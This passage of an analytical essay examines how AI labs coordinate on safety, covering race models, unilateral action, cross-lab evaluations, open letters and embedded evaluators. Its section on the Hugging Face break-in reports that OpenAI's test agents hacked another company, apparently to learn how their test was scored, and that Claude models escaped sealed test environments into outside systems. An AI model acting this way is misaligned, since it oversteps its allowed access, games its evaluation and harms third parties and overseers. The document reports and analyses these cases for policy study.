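More recent models let firms watch one another and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance a technology until they decide to stop, after which they cannot restart. Pushing the technology further risks a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a long enough delay, racing until disaster strikes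 can be an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by changing course alone.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, faster monitoring can do harm. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second, which can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, although even faster monitoring restores it.

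In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and unrestricted racing is not. In between, either can happen, much as in the assurance game. In one example from this middle range, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will race regardless. The firm earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. A firm that cares only about profit will therefore race, even though the difference is less than 2 per cent.

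Firms can also keep their best models secret for a while before selling them. This lets a firm speed up and build a lead before its rival can react, so when the risk is in the middle range, restraint may last only if the period of secrecy is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the firms, such as the research group METR, could shorten it. If the risk is low enough, though, the firms won't slow down however open they are with each other.

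These results seem more relevant to AI labs than the 2013 model, because real labs respond to one another. But both models have only two firms, which agree on how large the risk is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A lab that thinks the risk is low may race against one that thinks it is high, even if each believes the other is sincere. More competitors probably make restraint harder too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which an industry divided among more firms puts more of its resources into speed.

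Experiments offer only modest support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but increased the chance of a setback if that player won. Neither raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent nor participants' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose unsafe development. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

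The participants seem to have reacted more to each other's behaviour than to the danger. The researchers had not predicted this, so it should be tested again. The game also wasn't a pure assurance game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has language models play it, points out that the unsafe choice pays better in any single round whatever the opponent does. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster at one AI lab might hurt everyone.

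### When one lab can act for all

Labs that want the same outcome and trust one another's motives can still make harmful decisions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Each member judges whether an action would do more good than harm, and some judge too optimistically. If members act whenever they think the action is worthwhile, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

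Suppose five labs could each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41 per cent. With ten labs, it rises to 65 per cent. Real labs hire similar people and read the same papers, so they will often make the same mistake. If they always did, the chance of a release would stay at 10 per cent however many labs there were.

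This gives a lab a reason to defer even when it finds its colleagues' argument unconvincing. If four competent labs have looked at similar evidence and held back, the fifth should suspect that it has made the mistake. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth for the same reason, because whoever wins has probably overestimated its value. Bostrom and colleagues use the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" for deferring without being persuaded, as AI21 Labs did over GPT-2.

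But if everyone defers to whoever is worried, the most worried lab has a veto. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in reverse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. If each of the five labs also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, vetoes will block 41 per cent of safe releases. The problem gets worse if individual researchers can object. If 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

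The labs could vote instead. If their mistakes are independent, different rules give these results:

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model is released | Chance that a safe model is withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five must approve | 0.05% | 8% |
| Any lab may veto | 0.001% | 41% |

A simple majority greatly reduces both errors. If a dangerous release would do far more harm than a needless delay, the labs might require four votes for release. Shared mistakes would make every voting rule less reliable, and a lab that intends to release regardless of the outcome would make the vote pointless. It is also unclear who should vote. The labs able to build a model may be unusually optimistic about it, since more worried groups may never have tried. The decision may also affect millions of people outside the labs.

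Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies besides voting. Labs can first share their evidence and reasons, although some details may be too dangerous to share, and people who have heard every argument may still disagree. A lab that cannot consult the others can set itself a higher standard before acting, or imagine how they would vote. The group can also leave the decision to an existing institution or to one member. Even an arbitrary way of choosing that member, such as picking the tallest, would remove the bias towards action, though few groups would accept it.

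*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* presses an objection that Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who ignored their contemporaries' disapproval. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. They add that scholars were once far too deferential for other reasons, whereas science now rewards originality, so the curse may do more harm today. This is plausible, but they have no count of good and bad unilateral acts to support it.

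A worried employee who explains her concern to the people who decide is doing what Bostrom and colleagues recommend first, which is to share reasons. Someone could still turn the same argument against her, since most of her colleagues may think she should keep quiet. Their disagreement should give her more pause if she is considering publishing the details of a dangerous method, because she would be making an irreversible choice for everyone.

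### Goodwill and verification

Labs can become more confident in one another in two ways. One is trust in goodwill, or expecting another lab to be careful because of what its people value. The other is verification, or checking what the lab does. In the assurance game, either can raise q above two-thirds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where a lab that races alone scores 5, goodwill is enough only if the labs care about more than these payoffs. Verification can help even selfish labs if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each lab is careful until it sees the other race, and then races in every round after that. Compared with staying careful, a lab that cheats gains one point per round until the other notices, and loses two per round afterwards. If the other notices after one round, cheating leaves a lab worse off on average as long as the chance of each further round is above 33 per cent. If it takes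 three rounds, the chance must be above 69 per cent. Inspection may therefore be useless if it is slow and the race is fast, or if a single lead would settle the race.

Verification can replace goodwill when inspectors can see the conduct that matters and other labs can respond in time. The labs still have to trust the inspectors, and trust each other not to hide anything from them. Because Armstrong and colleagues found danger in knowing a rival's exact position, the inspectors might tell the other labs only whether a lab has stayed within an agreed limit, not how close it is to that limit.

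Goodwill can replace verification when a lab has little to gain by cheating and a broken promise would do little harm. GPT-2 was probably such a case, and several groups held back their copies without inspection. Goodwill is a weaker basis for restraint when cheating could win a market or cause a catastrophe. Labs will still need some goodwill in those cases, because no agreement can foresee every situation, and inspectors can test a model more easily than they can find out whether its developers listen to a worried colleague.

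## How AI labs treat one another's safety concerns

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Rivals rarely examine each other's work so directly, and both companies let a competitor describe their products' faults in public.

### Testing a rival's models

Anthropic and OpenAI tested only models the other had already released, using its paid developer API. Each lab relaxed some of the external filters that normally block dangerous requests, because they would have interfered with the tests. The labs exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Anthropic could not run tests that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

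In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic used one version of Claude to play users in thousands of invented situations and another to score the replies. They found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their instructions encouraged cooperation, they often gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to make bombs or plan terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 was somewhat too eager to please, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage users who seemed delusional.

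OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were the best of those tested at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them. The Claude models were worse than its own o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. On questions likely to make a model invent facts, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

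OpenAI and Anthropic each published results that flattered the other, which suggests that neither wanted only to advertise itself. The results are less useful for ranking the labs, as both warned. In one test, OpenAI reused attacks that its testers had developed against particular models, so Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody looked for.

Neither lab risked much, because no release depended on the results and so neither had to decide whether to delay one over a rival's concerns. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the reports appeared, and it said in its own report that the new model had improved on several of the faults. It also said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. By September 2026 the labs had not extended the exercise to unreleased models, where warnings could be more useful but a leak could also do more damage.

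On 1 August 2025, between the tests and the reports, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude and accused OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service. It promised to keep access open for safety testing. This suggests that a narrow agreement with clear limits can survive a wider dispute between labs.

### Private warnings and joint papers

Labs also exchange warnings privately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, threats involving advanced models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

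A lab that reports a flaw admits that its own model has one, and may help a competitor that hasn't found it yet. In return, it learns about flaws that others have found, perhaps before an attacker tries them on its own products. This exchange is worthwhile when the same trick works on everyone's models, but less so when a lab has discovered an alarming capability that its rivals don't yet have, because they also learn from the warning what is possible and that they are behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race suggests that such news can make both sides less careful.

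The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members have passed on, or whether any led a member to change a release. NASA's reporting system for pilots also keeps its sources secret, but it publishes how many reports it receives and how many alerts it issues. The forum could probably publish similar counts without revealing confidential information.

Researchers from competing labs also write papers together. In July 2025 about 40 people, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this reasoning for signs that the model intends to do something wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that some ways of training models could make the written reasoning less honest or harder to understand, and asked developers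 to take that into account. A lab that followed this advice might have to give up a more efficient method, and the paper could not bind any lab to follow it.

That October, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attack succeeded. The paper is a good example of organised scepticism across companies. The researchers were testing methods, many of them from universities, so they did not have to call any lab irresponsible.

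### What competition law allows

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar rule. Labs can usually publish research together or agree on how to run a test. Agreeing to postpone products or improve them more slowly is much riskier legally, because customers would lose the benefits of competition.

Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, saying in effect that a profession could not decide for itself that competition was too dangerous. Labs could reply that they would be delaying a particular hazard and would still compete in other ways, but a court might not agree.

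The legal risk depends on how labs coordinate. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work, and other developers, once notified, pause related work until the danger is under control. The paper considers four versions, in which developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire a single auditor whose findings bind them all, or are required by law to pause. A lab that decides alone to pause or obeys a law is fairly safe from competition law. Mutual agreements and shared auditors carry the most legal risk because they rely on an agreement between competitors, but they would also give each lab more assurance about the others than a voluntary pause.

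The law makes it easier for labs to share knowledge than to agree on restraint, so a lab can warn its rivals about a danger quite freely but may need legal advice before asking them to stop.

### The dispute over Grok 4

On 9 July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the document in which labs usually report their safety tests. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who was working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of documentation reckless, though he admitted that other labs' practices, including Anthropic's, also had problems. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results.

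xAI published a model card with test results on 20 August, about six weeks after the release. This is some evidence that public criticism works, but xAI was also under other pressure. It had promised governments a safety framework and missed its own deadline for one, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply that month. We cannot tell whether xAI would have published the card anyway.

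The critics' own employers were open to similar complaints. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Criticism from a competitor is easier to dismiss when the competitor has done much the same thing, even if the critic is sincere.

Leahy's norm does not forbid this kind of rebuke, since Barak and Marks were criticising a company for showing too little worry. Their criticism could also help labs cooperate. In the earlier assurance game example, if every lab that raced lost 0.5 in reputation, the trust a lab needs to cooperate would fall from 67 to 50 per cent.

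A rebuke can damage trust if critics target whatever is visible. A lab that publishes 200 pages of test results gives critics far more to attack than a lab that publishes nothing, and if it gets most of the abuse, it will learn to publish less. Barak and Marks avoided this by criticising xAI for not publishing a document, which xAI could answer by publishing one. They would have done more harm if they had mocked the results once they appeared, or treated xAI's engineers as fools. Barak said that he appreciated the company's scientists and engineers.

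### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay that collects reactions from that summer, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines. Five of Anthropic's seven co-founders and one of DeepMind's three also signed. Two smaller groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter.

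OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter through their corporate accounts. Dario Amodei signed it after it was published, and Sam Altman had not signed when the essay was written. Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had not signed either, and their companies had not endorsed it.

The letter did not commit any lab to slowing down. The essay quotes Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, who thought the letter's main purpose was to create common knowledge. If the labs were in something like an assurance game, each first had to learn that the others were also willing to stop. Hashim thought the American labs could solve their part fairly easily through regulation. The harder part was China, which he expected to require talks, a treaty, and technology to check that both countries were complying.

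A signature is weak evidence of what a company will do, since the signer gives up little and the letter asks mainly for government help. It may matter more inside a lab. A junior researcher who favours slowing down now knows that her chief scientist has publicly said something similar, so she has less reason to fear sounding like a crank.

The essay's author also reports a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the letter and used the smaller organisations as a front, partly to avoid trouble under competition law. He gives this about a 30 per cent chance. There is no direct evidence for it, but it illustrates a difficulty with competition law, since companies that openly coordinated to prevent a disaster might look like a cartel.

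### Disclosing the Hugging Face break-in

That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had held back a larger model in 2019 out of courtesy over GPT-2. On 16 July Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it, and then said so publicly.

OpenAI was more candid than it had to be in the short run, as Hugging Face's own analysis had not identified the attacker. But it might have been found out later, which would have looked much worse. OpenAI later said that one of the models involved was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and that it had shut the model down and restricted access to it. Altman said that OpenAI had also paused training. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* treats the pause as evidence against the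 theory that the story was marketing, because a pause disrupts a company's products and profits, but says this view would change if OpenAI turned out to have needed the pause for some other reason.

In August OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own accounts. METR tests advanced models, and Redwood studies how to keep control of models that may not be trustworthy. METR could examine records of the agents' reasoning and of the messages they had sent one another. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how their test was scored, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI showed outsiders far less about GPT-2.

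But both groups depended on OpenAI for their records and had to respect its confidentiality. They could say a good deal about what the agents had done, but much less about the company's decisions before and after the attack. An investigator who sees the agents' messages but not the managers' cannot tell whether anyone raised a concern about the test beforehand or what answer they got.

Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July. Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off, and had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Some of the incidents dated back to April. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that METR was investigating them too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face case,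 including one about an Australian government website.

Anthropic spoke publicly ten days after OpenAI discovered its part in the attack, so OpenAI's candour may have encouraged Anthropic's. It is easier to admit a failure when a rival has just admitted a worse one, because the second company to confess looks honest rather than uniquely careless. If labs agreed in advance to disclose certain kinds of incident, none would have to take the risk of confessing first.

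Everyone involved also had a commercial interest. Hugging Face promotes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It reported that the leading closed models had refused to help it analyse the attack because their safeguards misclassified the request as hacking, and that a Chinese open-weight model had helped instead. The open model analysed the records after the attack had succeeded, and it did not identify who was responsible, but some people retold this as an open model defeating a closed one. The problem with the safeguards may still have been real and worth fixing.

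### Amodei's proposal and his rivals' replies

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that labs were improving their models faster than they could make them safe. His concern had grown because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He did not propose to stop training models, but he thought that an extra year or two of safety work before they reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

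Under Amodei's plan, each lab would first give a permanent team of outside evaluators employee-like access to check whether the lab did what it claimed. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast they advanced without checks. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

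Outside evaluators come first because the later steps depend on labs believing one another. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outside evaluators could tell rival labs whether to believe those pages, so the labs wouldn't have to inspect one another.

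Altman replied the same day. Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, called evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea, and promised that OpenAI would "do the same". Musk wrote, "Dario is right," but didn't say what xAI would do. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support.

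Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A lab that delays a dangerous model has done more than one that only signs a letter. But his reply does not address the problem of a lab that would like to delay but expects to lose customers to a competitor that won't.

Governments were less receptive than most of the executives. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not overtake the democracies, which made it difficult to ask China for trust.

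Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so sceptics could read the essay as publicity, as they had read OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. It was more useful to ask whether Anthropic and OpenAI would give the evaluators access.

### What the evaluators were given

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture may do the work honestly, but a rival lab that wanted reassurance about Anthropic would have reason to prefer a different evaluator.

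On 15 October Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's largest published arrangement was with Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers. The table compares the METR and Apollo terms, based on UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

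| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and handling of risk | Whether selected models try to subvert human control, in agreed periods |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | OpenAI chooses which staff may talk, and Apollo can suggest others |
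| Publication | Anthropic cannot block a report | Apollo can publish its own conclusions |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because it is unfavourable |
| Explaining the limits | METR can say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees | Apollo can say what it could not check or show |

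METR's terms come close to what Amodei promised, but they apply only to the highest of Anthropic's three levels of evaluator. At the lowest level, organisations such as the biosafety group SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's other three evaluators have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work.

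Several safety researchers complained that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the two cannot discuss anything of substance without first involving OpenAI.

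Under this rule, the company will find out if a worried employee goes to an outsider in the next office, hoping for someone easier to approach than her manager. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. OpenAI told the broadcaster that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

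Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of evaluators but judged that it fell short of the pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement several companies had signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on a later essay by Amodei, argues that neither lab was giving full employee-like access. It offers a fairly innocent explanation, that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, which makes such access expensive and annoying to provide.

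There may also be too few evaluators. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people could not audit a leading lab. Anthropic had compared METR to the inspectors who work permanently inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that bank inspectors work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades. Irene Solaiman led OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2 and now heads policy at Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), she said that access mattered, but so did evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

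Still, evaluators inside a lab can see things that tests of a finished model cannot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack happened long before any release, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Whether a lab's own monitors work and how it responds to their alarms also depend more on the company than on the model. By late November, the two labs had kept part of their promise but had mostly not yet shown what the evaluators would find.

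### Does courtesy protect the labs?

Some people who worry about AI think outsiders have treated the labs far too gently. In September 2026, one such critic argued that safety researchers give AI companies the benefit of the doubt because they know many of the employees and find them decent and competent. According to the critic, these researchers politely question people who cannot change company policy or have strong reasons not to, while the companies decide what outsiders may examine, publish thoughtful essays about risk, and keep racing.

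The critic compared this with the case of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of human embryos that became babies. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, and the critic thought their anger led to a quick international response. The comparison is imperfect because most scientists already agreed that nobody should do such an experiment, while AI researchers have no such agreement about training a more capable model.

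The critic's more practical suggestion was to judge labs by actions that would hurt a company acting in bad faith. He would give little weight to essays, open letters and promises to do better, and much more to backing a law that would hurt the lab's own business or giving up control over what evaluators publish. He put the chance that any leading lab would give up that control within a year at 10 per cent. The following month, Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's reports. It kept a limited right to remove information, so he might not count this as a full success, but it suggests he was somewhat too pessimistic.

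The usual reply is that outsiders depend on labs to give them access voluntarily. METR had no legal power to enter Anthropic or OpenAI, and its staff have found labs' reluctance to share information a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity. If evaluators treated every disclosure as a scandal, labs could invite friendlier evaluators. Lab employees would also be less willing to explain what went wrong if they expected to be mocked for it.

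This is true, but it also explains why the critic is worried. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to write gently, just as the honest adviser in Morris's model has a reason to sound reassuring. The evaluator may not notice she is doing it. Funding from outside the lab helps, and so do fixed terms, particularly if the lab cannot end the arrangement over a report it dislikes. Apollo's right to publish the limits on its own work also helps, because readers can then judge how much weight to give a favourable conclusion.

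Punishing a company for what it discloses can discourage disclosure, but never punishing it would be worse. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Lawyers at other labs have presumably drawn conclusions about what to publish. A rule like the one for pilots, which forgives promptly reported mistakes but not accidents, would be lenient with a lab that reported a near miss inside its own systems but would still hold it responsible for a break-in at another company.

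Distinguishing between people and companies also helps. Leahy's norm protects a person who says she is worried, but it doesn't require anyone to accept a company's account of itself. The critic largely agreed. He wanted much more pressure on companies but conceded that people who fear public shaming are less likely to report misconduct, and that treating the more open labs harshly could make them less open. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because an engineer who wrote an incident report will probably take ridicule of it personally.

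A law could make evaluators less dependent on the labs' goodwill by giving them a right of entry, so they would not have to worry about being invited back. In his second essay, Amodei proposed that legislation should include embedded evaluators and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him. Evaluators would still need employees to talk to them, since employees know which tests people skipped and which questions nobody wanted to ask. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that kind of help is hard to get with a court order.
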